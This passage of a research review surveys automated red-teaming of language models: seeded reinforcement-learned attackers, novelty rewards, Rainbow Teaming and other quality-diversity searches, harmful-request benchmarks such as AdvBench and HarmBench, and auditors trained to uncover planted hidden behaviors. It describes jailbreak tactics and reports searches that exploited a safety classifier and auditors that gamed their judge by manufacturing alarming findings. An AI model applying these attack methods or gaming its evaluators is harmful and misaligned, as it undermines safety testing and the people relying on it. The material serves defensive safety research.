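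The design of the reward may be partly to blame. Since the comparison set never changes, an attacker that finds one kind of text far from it can keep earning the reward by repeating that kind of text. The size of the reward for a successful attack is also unclear. The team gives it as 1.0 when describing their best settings but 0.2 when describing these runs. If 0.2 is correct, a modest increase in distance could add more reward than a successful attack.

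Even in the good run, the team couldn't identify anything new about the attacks when they read them. So the improvement in embedding distance may have come mostly from changes in wording, although the attacker's higher success on unfamiliar goals suggests that it did learn something useful.

### Giving an attacker both

A novelty reward discourages an attacker from repeating its earlier attacks but doesn't specify what to try instead. A seed prompt can supply a target, though it gives the attacker no incentive to find more than one way to reach it. The two could therefore complement each other, and several studies have used both, in rather different ways.

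| Attacker | What it starts from | What the reward ties the attack to | What earns the novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, DiveR-CT | Ordinary text with no attack goal | Nothing | Distance from past attacks |
| RedTopic | An everyday scenario | The scenario | A different topic |
| ToxiPrompt | An attack written by a person | Nothing specific to the seed | Difference from the rest of the batch |
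| General-purpose attacker | A goal and a disguise | The broad goal | Distance from a fixed set of attacks |
| CoFiBreak | A harmful goal | The goal | A rare tactic and different content |

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains an attacker first for novelty and then for success, starting from 12,911 prompts based on Anthropic's archive of human attacks. In the first stage, the attacker learns to write continuations that differ from one another in words and embeddings, and a second model paraphrases them. In the second stage, the attacker learns to draw toxic replies, while a gradually weakening KL penalty keeps it close to the first-stage attacker.

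| Attacker | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Toxicity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| CALM | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.03 | 0.65 |

ToxiPrompt's attacker therefore did better on both measures. But Lee and Lee report variety mainly by counting shared and repeated words, and thousands of different human prompts share few words whatever tactics they use. They found that removing any of several parts of the method reduced both variety and toxicity. No test removed only the human prompts or only the first stage's novelty reward, so either could explain the better results.

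RedTopic comes closer to separating the two effects. Its attacker starts from a Reddit scenario and earns a consistency reward when the target's reply stays close to that scenario in embedding space. The scenario is only a partial anchor because it supplies a setting but leaves the harmful goal to the attacker. Ding and colleagues trained the attacker without the consistency reward and separately added their topic reward to DiveR-CT.

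| Attacker | Reward for new topics | Reward for staying near a scenario | Success rate | Topic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT | No | No | 79.9% | 0.02 |
| DiveR-CT with topic reward | Yes | No | 48.1% | 0.05 |
| RedTopic without consistency reward | Yes | No | 61.8% | 0.03 |
| RedTopic | Yes | Yes | 23.6% | 0.14 |

The topic reward alone increased topic distance only slightly, and the anchor accounted for most of the remaining increase. Ding and colleagues credit their reward design and training algorithm for RedTopic's lead over the modified DiveR-CT. The algorithm probably doesn't explain the lead, because replacing it with ordinary PPO left the average success rate and topic distance about the same and mainly made the runs less consistent.

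A rough calculation suggests that the anchor nearly doubled the part of the reward that combines harm with topic distance. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the attacker without the consistency reward averaged about 0.03 per attempt on this part, and the anchored one about 0.06. The unanchored attacker could have made the same gain by behaving like the anchored one, but training never led it to do so, so the novelty reward alone apparently guided training poorly.

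The anchor cut the success rate by more than half. Seeds that named only a broad category of harm spread the topics further apart, to a distance of 0.28, but success fell to 6.7 percent. The study didn't test an attacker with the anchor and no topic reward, so we can't tell whether the scenarios alone would have kept the topics apart.

NVIDIA made the opposite comparison by adding a diversity reward while keeping the seeds the same, but its results conflict. No study has trained the same attacker with seeds alone, a novelty reward alone, both, and neither.

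*CoFiBreak* has the most promising way to combine them. Like OpenAI's multi-step reward, it compares attacks that share a goal, so the attacker can't earn a novelty reward just by changing the subject. A judge labels the tactics in each attack, and the attacker earns more for tactics that are rare among its other attempts at that goal. A second reward measures embedding distance after subtracting the goal, much like OpenAI's style version. Both rewards apply only to attacks that pass a threshold for success, which prevents the attacker from earning them with nonsense.

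Against Llama-3.1-8B, this attacker succeeded at least once in ten tries on 98.8 percent of the AdvBench goals. Its diversity score was 2.1 times that of the earlier method with the closest success rate. Against three newer commercial models, it found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct working tactics as the strongest earlier attackers. These tactics were counted with a finer list than the one used in training. The count is better evidence of variety than a gain in embedding distance, because an attacker can't raise it just by changing a detail such as the city where a story is set.

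## What does quality-diversity search cover that seeded training does not?

Quality-diversity search sorts attacks into categories that the developers chose beforehand and saves the best attack in each. A weak but working attack therefore survives if it is the best in its category, even when the attacker finds a stronger one in another category. A seed fixes an attack's goal, and a novelty reward makes repetition less rewarding, but neither guarantees that the weaker attack survives. The usual algorithm for quality-diversity search is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

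### One update of a small grid

MAP-Elites stores the attacks it finds in a grid called the archive. For example, the rows could be three kinds of harm and the columns three tactics, with each cell showing the judge's score for the best attack of that type so far.

| | Fictional framing | Assumed role | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Private data | 0.70 | 0.30 | empty |
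| Fraud | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The algorithm picks a stored attack at random, such as the fictional insult that scores 0.90. It alters the attack, tries the new version on the target and works out which cell the new version belongs in. Suppose the new version is a request for private data from someone in an assumed role, and it scores 0.45. That cell already holds an attack that scores 0.30, so the new attack replaces it. The algorithm would have discarded the new attack if it had scored 0.25. If the new attack had belonged in the empty cell, the algorithm would have kept it at any score.

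The new attack scores 0.45, half as much as the 0.90 fictional insult it came from, but it doesn't have to beat that insult because the two belong to different cells. Even a fictional insult that scored 0.99 could replace only the old fictional insult. By contrast, for an attacker trained with a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$, the gap between the two scores would multiply the odds in favor of the stronger attack by $e^9$, or about 8,100. The update raises the sum of the scores in the grid from 3.70 to 3.85, and coverage stays at eight cells out of nine.

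### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Its grid has ten harm categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and emotional manipulation. The attacker was an ordinary language model, Llama 2 70B, with no extra training. It wrote the starting prompts from the harm categories, without human examples, and then rewrote stored attacks.

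They changed MAP-Elites in one important way, by choosing the cell before writing the attack. The model takes a stored attack and rewrites it twice, first to fit the new cell's harm category and then to fit its style. The search favors cells whose attacks are still weak. At the team's setting, a cell with a score of 0.2 should come up about 1,100 times as often as one with a score of 0.9. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would favor strong cells, but the team's description makes the intention clear.)

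A judge then compares the target's replies to the new attack and the stored one, and the cell keeps the attack that drew the more harmful reply. The team tried replacing this comparison with a score from the safety classifier Llama Guard. The attacks' success rate then rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, so the search had probably begun to exploit the classifier.

After 2,000 rounds, all 100 cells held a prompt. GPT-4 counted about 92 percent of them as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are averages over three runs. In a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81 percent of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 83 percent of the time. The target models are small and old, so we can infer little about current models from these rates.

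Two simpler versions of the search did worse. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote stored attacks without moving them to a different cell. Part of the method's success therefore comes from adapting attacks that work in one cell to another. A seeded attacker also carries over what it learns from one goal to the next, but it can then end up using the same tactic for every seed, whereas the rewriting step in Rainbow Teaming specifies a different style for each column.

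### Does each cell hold a different attack?

The rewriting model doesn't always follow its instructions. Rainbow Teaming puts each prompt in the cell it was written for without checking the prompt's style, so nearly identical prompts can fill several cells. To prevent this, it discards any new prompt worded too much like the one it was rewritten from, which removes about 24 percent of new prompts. The table shows the effect on the final archive.

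| | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search reused very effective prompts across cells. It still filled the grid and succeeded more often, but a developer would have learned less from the result. The filter compares only wording, not tactics, and it compares each prompt only with its immediate parent, so two similar prompts with different parents can both pass.

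Another limit is that each cell keeps a single prompt. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit by keeping every prompt that scores above 0.6. Against Ministral-8B, its search collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, and the paper reports similar diversity for the two methods. But because Self-BLEU is slow to compute on large sets, the paper measures diversity using only the best prompt from each cell, so we don't know how varied the other 10,300 or so prompts are. The method filters out similarly worded prompts among new candidates, but then adds them to a cell based only on their score, so a cell could slowly fill up with rewordings of one attack.

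The one-prompt version also succeeded far more often than Rainbow Teaming. On one set of starting prompts, its success rate against Ministral-8B was 95.55 percent, compared with 54.36 percent for Rainbow Teaming. On another set, against Gemma-2-9b-it, the rates were 89.04 and 2.84 percent. I would be cautious about the size of these gains because Dang and colleagues use a small version of Llama Guard 3 to choose prompts and a larger version to grade them. Samvelyan's team had already found that choosing prompts by a Llama Guard score inflates success as measured by Llama Guard. A grader from another model family would have made the comparison fairer.

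### Training attackers to fill the grid

Both of these searches produce a list of prompts. Wang and colleagues instead train attackers that can keep writing new ones. Their grid has 14 harm categories and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. For each attempt, they choose a cell and name its category and style in the attacker's instructions. The reward is

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_y\bigl[p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\bigr]$$

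where $p(c \mid x,y)$ is the probability, according to a judge, that the exchange belongs to harm category $c$, $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ uses style $s$, and $r(x,y)$ is the harm score of reply $y$. Suppose the attacker is supposed to use slang but writes a fictional framing that scores 0.9 for harm and 0.9 for category. If the judge gives it a 0.1 probability of being slang, it earns 0.08. A weaker attack in real slang that scores 0.6 for harm and 0.8 for both category and style earns 0.38.

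Each cell is in effect a seed that contains a broad goal and a tactic, and the reward depends on whether the attack matches both. NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker also had a tactic in each seed, but its reward didn't depend on whether the attack used that tactic.

The team trains four small attackers, each responsible for some of the styles. Every 400 steps, the team reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets the ones it already writes most. The attackers learn by the GFlowNet method, partly from attacks stored in a grid. A new attack can replace only a weaker one in its own cell, so many successful fictional framings can't displace the few examples of slang.

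The table compares this system with other methods. Results for the searches and the reinforcement-learned attackers are averages over five runs. Each entry gives coverage, then the QD-Score, out of a maximum of 154. The attackers in the first two rows learned only by imitating example attacks. Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier attacks to Rainbow Teaming.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
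|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no cell named | 60% (52) | 69% (52) | 73% (80) |
| Imitation, cell named | 75% (64) | 83% (66) | 82% (101) |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% (64) | 58% (64) | 68% (81) |
| GFlowNet | 74% (80) | 75% (77) | 80% (101) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32) | 66% (53) | 46% (60) |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% (46) | 82% (75) | 54% (65) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% (102) | 98% (94) | 98% (130) |

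Training the attacker in the first row with plain reinforcement learning lowered its coverage against all three targets. Naming a cell in the instructions raised coverage by 9 to 15 points before any reinforcement learning, making it at least as broad as the GFlowNet attacker's. This is some of the best evidence that a seed with a goal and a tactic widens an attacker's coverage, although the team reports no error bars for the imitation rows.

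Training with the grid then raised coverage to nearly 100 percent. The gain in QD-Score came almost entirely from filling more cells, because the attacks in the filled cells weren't consistently stronger than the GFlowNet's. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm score of 0.62 to 0.86 for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and 0.67 to 0.82 for the GFlowNet.

Rainbow Teaming looks much weaker here than in its original study, where it filled every cell. One reason is that judges now decided where each prompt belonged, so a prompt written for the slang column counted as slang only if it read like slang. The comparison also put it at a disadvantage, because Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from a raw set of prompts that covered 11 to 13 percent of the grid, while the trained attackers first learned from an improved set that covered 32 to 37 percent.

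Wang's team also checked whether the result depended on GPT-4.1, which had labeled the styles. When a newer open model relabeled the same prompts, their system's QD-Score fell by 2 to 10 percent but remained well above the scores of the other trained attackers. The team didn't run a similar check on the harm scores, which came from Llama Guard 3, the same model that had supplied the reward.

Having four attackers seems less important than naming a cell for each attempt. Against Gemma-2-9B, two attackers covered 96 percent of the grid, and both four and eight covered 98 percent. In a separate experiment with smaller targets, which started with several ordinary GFlowNet attackers, storing attacks in a grid improved coverage, and then naming a cell for each attempt improved it further.

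### A bonus for each new cell

A less directive approach lets the attacker choose its own cells and gives it a bonus the first time it succeeds in each one. Two Stanford students tried this in a small course project, using Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells. They trained an attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B for 500 conversations of three turns each, against another copy of the same model. Besides the bonus, the attacker received a reward of 1 for each success. Some runs also penalized it for returning to a cell where it already succeeded more than half the time. The students then tested each final attacker on 500 new conversations.

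| Weight on the bonus | Penalty for easy cells | Success rate | Cells with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 91.4% | 24 |
| 0.3 | None | 34.6% | 8 |
| 0.5 | None | 67.6% | 25 |
| 0.9 | None | 76.4% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.6% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6% | 4 |

The largest bonus added four cells and lowered the success rate by 15 points. Results at the weights in between vary too much to show a steady trade-off. The attacker with a weight of 0.3 had succeeded 91 percent of the time after 300 conversations, before its training went wrong. There was apparently only one run per setting, so a difference of a few cells could be chance, and so could the good result with the small penalty. The bonus did spread the successes more evenly. Without it, two cells accounted for 64 percent of all successes, compared with 31 percent at the largest weight.

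The project's more useful finding is that the attacker can forget attacks it has learned. In the six runs without the penalty, the final attacker succeeded in 6 to 17 fewer cells than it had reached over the course of training. The bonus rewards the attacker for reaching a cell once but not for staying able to reach it, so later updates can erase the skill. An archive avoids this problem because it keeps the prompt that filled each cell. A red team that trains an attacker could therefore get more out of it by saving every success during training, which would take almost no extra effort.

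### Who chooses the axes?

A grid can only show differences along its own axes. The grid in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. Every attack made the same vague placeholder request, so the grid can't show which harms a target will help with. The search filled 36 cells, or 17 percent, but many of the others may be impossible to fill because an attack's length depends heavily on its template and encoding.

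None of the attacks in the filled cells got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply. Mitra tested no other search method, and the judge mostly looked for stock refusal phrases, so the study is weak evidence about the method or the targets. It does show that a coverage figure means little without a description of the axes.

Samvelyan's team names fixed categories as a limitation and suggests that future searches could discover their own. Shelar and Desell (2026) tested a similar idea in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. Their search groups similar prompts into "species" as it runs, instead of using a grid, and uses the groups to decide which prompts to alter next. It stops drawing on groups that stop improving. They tried two measures of similarity and two grouping methods, with ten runs for each combination. Every run started from the same 50 prompts and tested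 2,000.

The choice of similarity measure greatly affected how varied the strong prompts were. One measure was the distance between embeddings, and the other used a model that estimates whether one text implies another. One of the grouping methods links prompts in chains, so if a fraud prompt resembles a second prompt and the second resembles a privacy prompt, all three can be grouped together. With embeddings, this method produced groups that mostly covered one topic, and the strong prompts stayed spread across the starting topics. With the implication measure, it produced a few large groups of mixed topics, and most of the strong prompts were variants of a few starting prompts.

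The best prompts became less varied during the search in every combination, and using more groups didn't reliably increase their variety. The differences in attack strength were too uncertain to rank the methods. Shelar and Desell didn't test a fixed grid under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether one would have kept more variety. The similarity measure that replaced the fixed categories was also chosen in advance, and its effects are harder for developers to inspect than a list of categories.

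### What a grid adds to seeds, and what it costs

Seeded training and quality-diversity search both depend on lists that someone has to write. Seeded training uses a list of goals, while quality-diversity search uses a grid with goals as rows and tactics as columns. An attacker that uses one framing for every goal fills only one column. Developers can use the empty columns to decide what to try next, though these don't prove that the target resists those tactics.

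Developers can get much of this from seeds by writing a tactic into each seed and checking that the attack uses it, as Wang's system does. Quality-diversity search also keeps an archive of the best attack for each combination, which it can adapt for other combinations.

Grid rows are usually much broader than seeds, however. Any successful fraud prompt fills the fraud row, whatever kind of fraud it concerns. Samvelyan's team also tested specific goals by combining 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark with the same ten styles, which gave 1,000 prompts. They compared these with 2,000 prompts from PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model repeatedly refines an attack on one request. Both methods used the same language model to write attacks.

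| | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Requests obtained, by the benchmark's own classifier | 7 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Requests obtained, by Llama Guard | 41 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR on every measure. But by the more generous classifier, it succeeded on fewer than half of the requests, compared with more than 90 percent of the cells in its broad grid. OpenAI's anchored attacker showed a similar drop when judged on its seeds' goals. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended search is less likely to find a prompt for a particular behavior.

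Adding specific goals to the grid would take many more model calls. Each new prompt in Rainbow Teaming takes two calls to the rewriting model, one to the target and four to the judge. Rainbow Teaming gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 32 in another, so 2,000 rounds produce 32,000 or 64,000 candidate prompts, before the filter removes about a quarter of them. That is roughly comparable to the 36,864 attacks in one of Tava's training runs, and amounts to at least 320 candidates per cell. A grid with OpenAI's 654 test goals and ten styles would have 6,540 cells and need more than two million candidates at the same rate. The number could be lower, because neighboring goals could share attacks, or higher, because specific goals are harder to reach.

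Training an attacker takes many queries, but the attacker can then write an attack for a new seed in a single call. Wang's team reports that their system needs the same order of magnitude of model queries as the other trained attackers, but takes 48 hours rather than 112 because its four attackers can train in parallel. When the target changes, an archive needs a new search, or at least new tests. On average, Rainbow Teaming's prompts were half as successful against other models as against the one they were written for.

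Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using prompts from a grid search as starting examples for a trained attacker, or by adding them to its store of past attacks. Since those prompts use different tactics, they might give the attacker early successes with tactics it would otherwise abandon. None of these teams tested that combination, and none compared a grid search with an attacker trained on specific seeds under the same query budget.

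## How much does the choice of seeds limit what is found?

An attacker that follows its seeds can't find a harm that none of them describes. If a seed list covers half of the harms a developer should worry about, an attacker that succeeds on every seed will have a measured coverage of 100 percent, while the other half goes untested. Letting attackers stray from their seeds doesn't solve this, because those that did mostly drifted to a few easy subjects. How much the limit matters depends on what the lists contain and how well a trained attacker handles goals that weren't on them.

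### What is on the lists?

| Seed set | Size | Where the requests come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests | A 2023 study of text strings that trigger many harmful behaviors | About 58 distinct behaviors |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviors | People, guided by four companies' policies | Partly modeled on AdvBench |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 prompts with replies, some of them plain harmful requests | GPT-4, for 13 categories of risk | No independent count of duplicates |
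| Anthropic's archive | 38,961 attacks | Human testers | Similar prompts, few tactics |
| NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker | 36,220 prompts | A large model, from garak's goals | Mostly abusive or sexual language |

AdvBench supplied the seeds for Tava and for Bullwinkel and colleagues. Its requests concern harms such as threats, misinformation and cybercrime, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). Many of the requests are near-duplicates. When Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) merged requests for the same behavior in *HarmBench*, 58 distinct behaviors remained. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity between every pair of requests. At a strict threshold of 0.95, more than 45 percent of the requests had a match. At 0.85, 89 percent did, compared with 6 percent in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

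Repetition among the seeds limits how much variety they can preserve. With 520 different goals, the variety of goals $H(G)$ could reach 9.0 bits, but with 58 it can't exceed 5.9. Repetition also weakens tests on "unseen" requests. If Tava drew the 96 training requests at random and the 58 behaviors are equally common, the training set would contain about 49 of the behaviors, and a request kept out for testing would have about a four-in-five chance of sharing its behavior with a training request. The 79 percent success rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported on unseen AdvBench requests is therefore weak evidence about new goals.

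HarmBench is more varied. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary to guide them in writing behaviors by hand. This makes HarmBench the closest of the public lists to a taxonomy-derived seed set. Its seven categories include cybercrime, copyright violations, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. At the 0.85 threshold, Golchin and Wetter found partners for 16 percent of its behaviors, compared with 3.5 percent of a matching set of mathematics problems.

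But the lists are not independent. HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors follow the pattern of older lists, including AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (2024), another common test set, takes 18 percent of its behaviors from AdvBench and 27 percent from HarmBench and a related competition. An attacker trained on one list and tested on another will therefore be tested on some goals similar to those it trained on. This was probably the case when Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 80 percent of HarmBench requests.

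WildJailbreak, which supplied Self-RedTeam's seeds, comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Its team had GPT-4 write the plain, or "vanilla", harmful requests and then removed duplicates. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a related dataset with 13 subcategories, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. But broad categories don't guarantee even coverage. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025), Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues clustered the prompts of five benchmarks and found that WildGuard's leaned toward self-harm, while another benchmark's focused heavily on privacy.

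Anthropic's archive has a different weakness, which is that its prompts use few attack tactics. *WildTeaming* found only 66 distinct tactics in 500 of the archive's prompts. Those prompts averaged 1.8 tactics each, compared with 6.3 for attacks from real chat logs. The comparison favors the chat logs because it includes only logged prompts that got past a lightly safety-trained model. This weakness matters little to a developer who takes only the goals from the archive, as Beutel and colleagues did.

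A developer can generate a list of any length, but a long list can still be narrow. The NVIDIA team asked a large model for 100 examples and 20 disguises for each goal. Most of the goals are kinds of abusive or sexual language, and insults, profanity, bullying, threats, slurs and ethnic slurs each count as a separate goal.

### Seeds that teach the attacker nothing

Some seeds are poor even when they are unique. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,823 questions from six datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and reviewed about 18,000 replies. They kept 200 questions and had to modify most of those. The defective questions were mainly ones that targets don't refuse, that use artificial contexts, that have an obvious harmless use, or that are too vague to have a definite answer.

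Two of these defects directly affect training. A GRPO-trained attacker learns nothing from a request that the target never refuses, but the request still raises the reported success rate. Huang and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, failed to refuse about 40 percent of AdvBench, so an attacker could seem fairly successful against it without having learned anything. A vague seed affects scoring, because the judge can accept almost any reply on the subject.

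Golchin and Wetter also object that both lists use blunter language than any careful wrongdoer would put in a prompt. This matters less for a trained attacker than for a fixed test, since the attacker rewrites the requests. It would matter more if the attacker were rewarded for similarity to the seed, since that would pull its wording back toward the seed's.

### What a gap can hide

The target can be weakest against a kind of request that the seeds leave out. HarmBench includes 100 contextual behaviors, which AdvBench lacks. Each pairs a harmful request with the background material it depends on, such as a profile of a particular person. Mazeika and colleagues first tried the requests unaltered, with no attack.

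| Target | Standard requests that succeeded | Contextual requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 10% | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 9% |

A developer who tested this version of GPT-4 with only standard seeds would have thought it fairly safe. These models are old, and current ones may have a different weak spot, but developers still can't find a weak spot that their seeds don't cover.

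Models also differed in the category of harm where they were weakest. The Llama 2 and GPT models were weakest on misinformation, while Baichuan 2 and Starling were weakest on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A seed list without one of these categories would therefore have misjudged some models much more than others. Lists also go out of date. Huang and colleagues sorted their questions into 15 topics that earlier benchmarks commonly cover and five newer topics on which companies' policies disagree, such as professional medical and financial advice.

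### Can a trained attacker pursue a goal it has never seen?

The usual reply to the objection is that an attacker could still try goals that aren't on its seed list. The goal is part of the attacker's instructions, so a developer who thinks of a new harm can write a new seed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tests this reply more strictly than the other studies. Its attacker trained mostly on abusive language, while the held-out goals were mostly about code, such as malware, commands that interfere with a user's terminal, and programs that import packages that don't exist.

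Training raised the main attacker's success rate by 51 points on the training goals but by 8.5 points on the held-out ones. The attacker trained against Qwen3-8B gained 17 points on the held-out goals. Training helped on new goals, but only a sixth to a third as much as on familiar ones. The 17-point gain is slightly inflated because it comes from the attacker that did best of three on the held-out goals. Each attacker also comes from a single training run.

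The gap in success rates between the training and held-out goals is an imprecise measure of transfer, because a language model with a list of questions judged the training goals, while garak's programmed detectors judged the held-out ones. The malware detector missed some real successes, including code written in PowerShell. It also counted as successes some replies in which the target refused the exact request but supplied related code. The first error lowers the measured success rate and the second raises it, but the team didn't estimate the size of either.

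On several held-out goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded, because the process that wrote the seeds had changed the goal. For example, one detector checked for a web image whose address carried private data, but the seeds didn't make clear that the target had to produce an image. The attacker pursued a slightly different goal and got no credit. If a quarter of the goals had failed this way, the main attacker's gain on the rest would have been 11 points instead of 8.5.

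The attacker also seems to have become too specialized in its training goals. Success on those goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. The team chose its attackers by their success on the training goals, which is the wrong test for an attacker meant to handle new ones. A developer could set aside a few goals and stop training when success on them begins to fall.

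Transfer may also be poor because the goals call for different skills. Targets refuse to write slurs, so an attacker can learn to disguise the request. But importing a nonexistent package is a mistake, and a better disguise won't necessarily make it more likely.

When an attacker's training doesn't transfer to a new goal, the developer can train it on that goal. One pass through NVIDIA's training prompts took about 15 hours on two machines with eight processors each, which a large company can afford. This works reasonably well for harms that somebody has already thought of. It doesn't help find other harms, because people in this study still chose every goal and the large model only filled in examples.

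### Does it matter who writes the seeds?

Nobody seems to have trained the same reinforcement-learned attacker on human, policy-derived and generated seeds, or to have varied only the number of seeds. Tava tested six possible causes of narrowing, but not the choice of seeds. In the closest comparison, Ding and colleagues replaced everyday scenarios with broad harm categories, which spread the topics further apart but made most attacks fail.

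*AutoRed* (2025) compares original seeds with generated ones in two attack methods, AutoDAN and CodeChameleon. AutoDAN evolves prompts from earlier ones, and CodeChameleon disguises requests by fixed rules. Neither method trains an attacker by reinforcement learning.

| Method and target | Success with original seeds | Success with generated seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 60.8% | 56.4% |
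| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| CodeChameleon, Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 73.3% |
| CodeChameleon, Vicuna 7B | 68.7% | 41.1% |

The paper describes the results with generated seeds as a consistent improvement, but success rates fell in all four cases. The generated seeds came from a set that the team calls "Hard", so the rates may have fallen because the requests were more difficult. Success rates on different requests also can't show which seeds uncover more weaknesses.

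There is better evidence that people are a good source of tactics. *WildTeaming* extracted 105,438 tactics from chat logs, grouped them into about 5,700 distinct ones, and had an untrained model apply a random selection to each HarmBench request. It compared this method with PAIR, in which the model devises its own tactics. Against GPT-4, the two methods were almost equally likely to find at least one working attack for a request (80 and 79 percent). But when the rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different working attacks in 30 tries were averaged, the method using human tactics scored 60 percent and PAIR 45 percent. The methods differ in other ways too, so the human tactics may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is consistent with earlier experiments, in which naming a tactic in the seed widened an attacker's range.

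### Seeds that change during training

A seed list could grow as the attacker learns. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this by drawing 5,000 new seeds in each of three rounds. Its dataset has 16,000 training prompts, which the team collected through crowdsourcing, rewrote by hand and supplemented with public data. The prompts are sorted into 14 types, made up of five risk categories and nine attack styles. Each seed consists of three prompts of the same type, and the attacker has to write another.

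If the types are equally large, this allows about 3.5 billion different seeds, but they all recombine the same 16,000 prompts and add no new ones. The seeds also constrain the attacks only loosely, because the judge checks only whether the target's reply is unsafe. The team updates the attacker with direct preference optimization, a simpler method related to reinforcement learning that makes successful attacks more probable relative to failed ones for the same seed. The team also trains the target on the attacks in each round.

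After three rounds, the attacker succeeded on 57 percent of attempts against Llama 3 70B, up from 6 percent. The average similarity of its prompts to the training set fell from 0.41 to 0.35. To test whether the changing seeds explained the variety, Diao and colleagues gave the first attacker the seeds from every round and compared its prompts with those the successive attackers wrote. They conclude that the variety came mainly from updating the attacker.

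Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The average similarity between the two sets was low (0.39), so the updated attackers did write different prompts. But those prompts were slightly less varied overall, with a similarity of 0.47 within the set, compared with 0.42 within the first attacker's. Both sets also used the same seeds, so the test can't show what a better list of seeds would have added.

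To extend a list, developers need goals or tactics from outside it. Chat logs are a promising source because users don't follow the developer's taxonomy when they misuse a model. But *WildTeaming* started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, then kept only those in which a second classifier labeled the reply harmful. A kind of harm that either classifier misses would never reach the list.

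### Auditors that start from a scenario

A seed can also specify a situation without specifying what to find there. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, which Anthropic published in October, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models over several turns of conversation. Their work builds on Petri, an open-source auditing tool with a library of scenario seeds. In the main experiments, they planted a hidden behavior in the target's instructions for the auditor to uncover.

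They first tried rewarding the auditor for how concerning its findings looked, and also tried a reward of 1 or 0 on targets with a planted behavior. The auditors learned to exploit both, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions they hadn't established. A more robust reward came from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. As with GRPO's comparison within a seed, an easy scenario then gives the auditor no advantage. Adding targets with no hidden behavior kept false alarms rare.

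The best auditor, a trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. The trained Haiku also did well on harder targets whose hidden behavior came from fine-tuning.

To see how the auditors' strategies changed, Rosu and Wang had a model summarize 81,000 transcripts, then clustered the summaries into 14 types of strategy and grouped these into five categories. The auditor with the 1-or-0 reward became aggressive and manipulative, while the one rewarded for concerning findings tended to press the target for a confession or fail outright. The best auditor settled on controlled experiments, varying the framing and the scenario and treating the target's replies as data. Auditors that trained against several families of targets kept a wider mix of strategies, much as Wallace and colleagues found with attackers.

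The pressured confessions closely resemble collapse in attackers, since the auditor settled on something that scored well with the judge. The convergence on experiments resembles it only partly. Both would lower a count of strategies, but an auditor that always experiments can still ask each target different questions and find different things, while an attacker that always writes a thriller keeps finding the same weakness. However, if a behavior appears only under some other kind of questioning, every audit would miss it.

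Scenario seeds limit what an auditor finds less than a list of goals does, because the auditor can find a behavior that its seed doesn't mention. Some limit remains because the reward that worked depended on planted behaviors, which people also had to choose, and an auditor may be poor at noticing a kind of misbehavior that none of its training targets had.

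## Do more varied attacks make the target safer?

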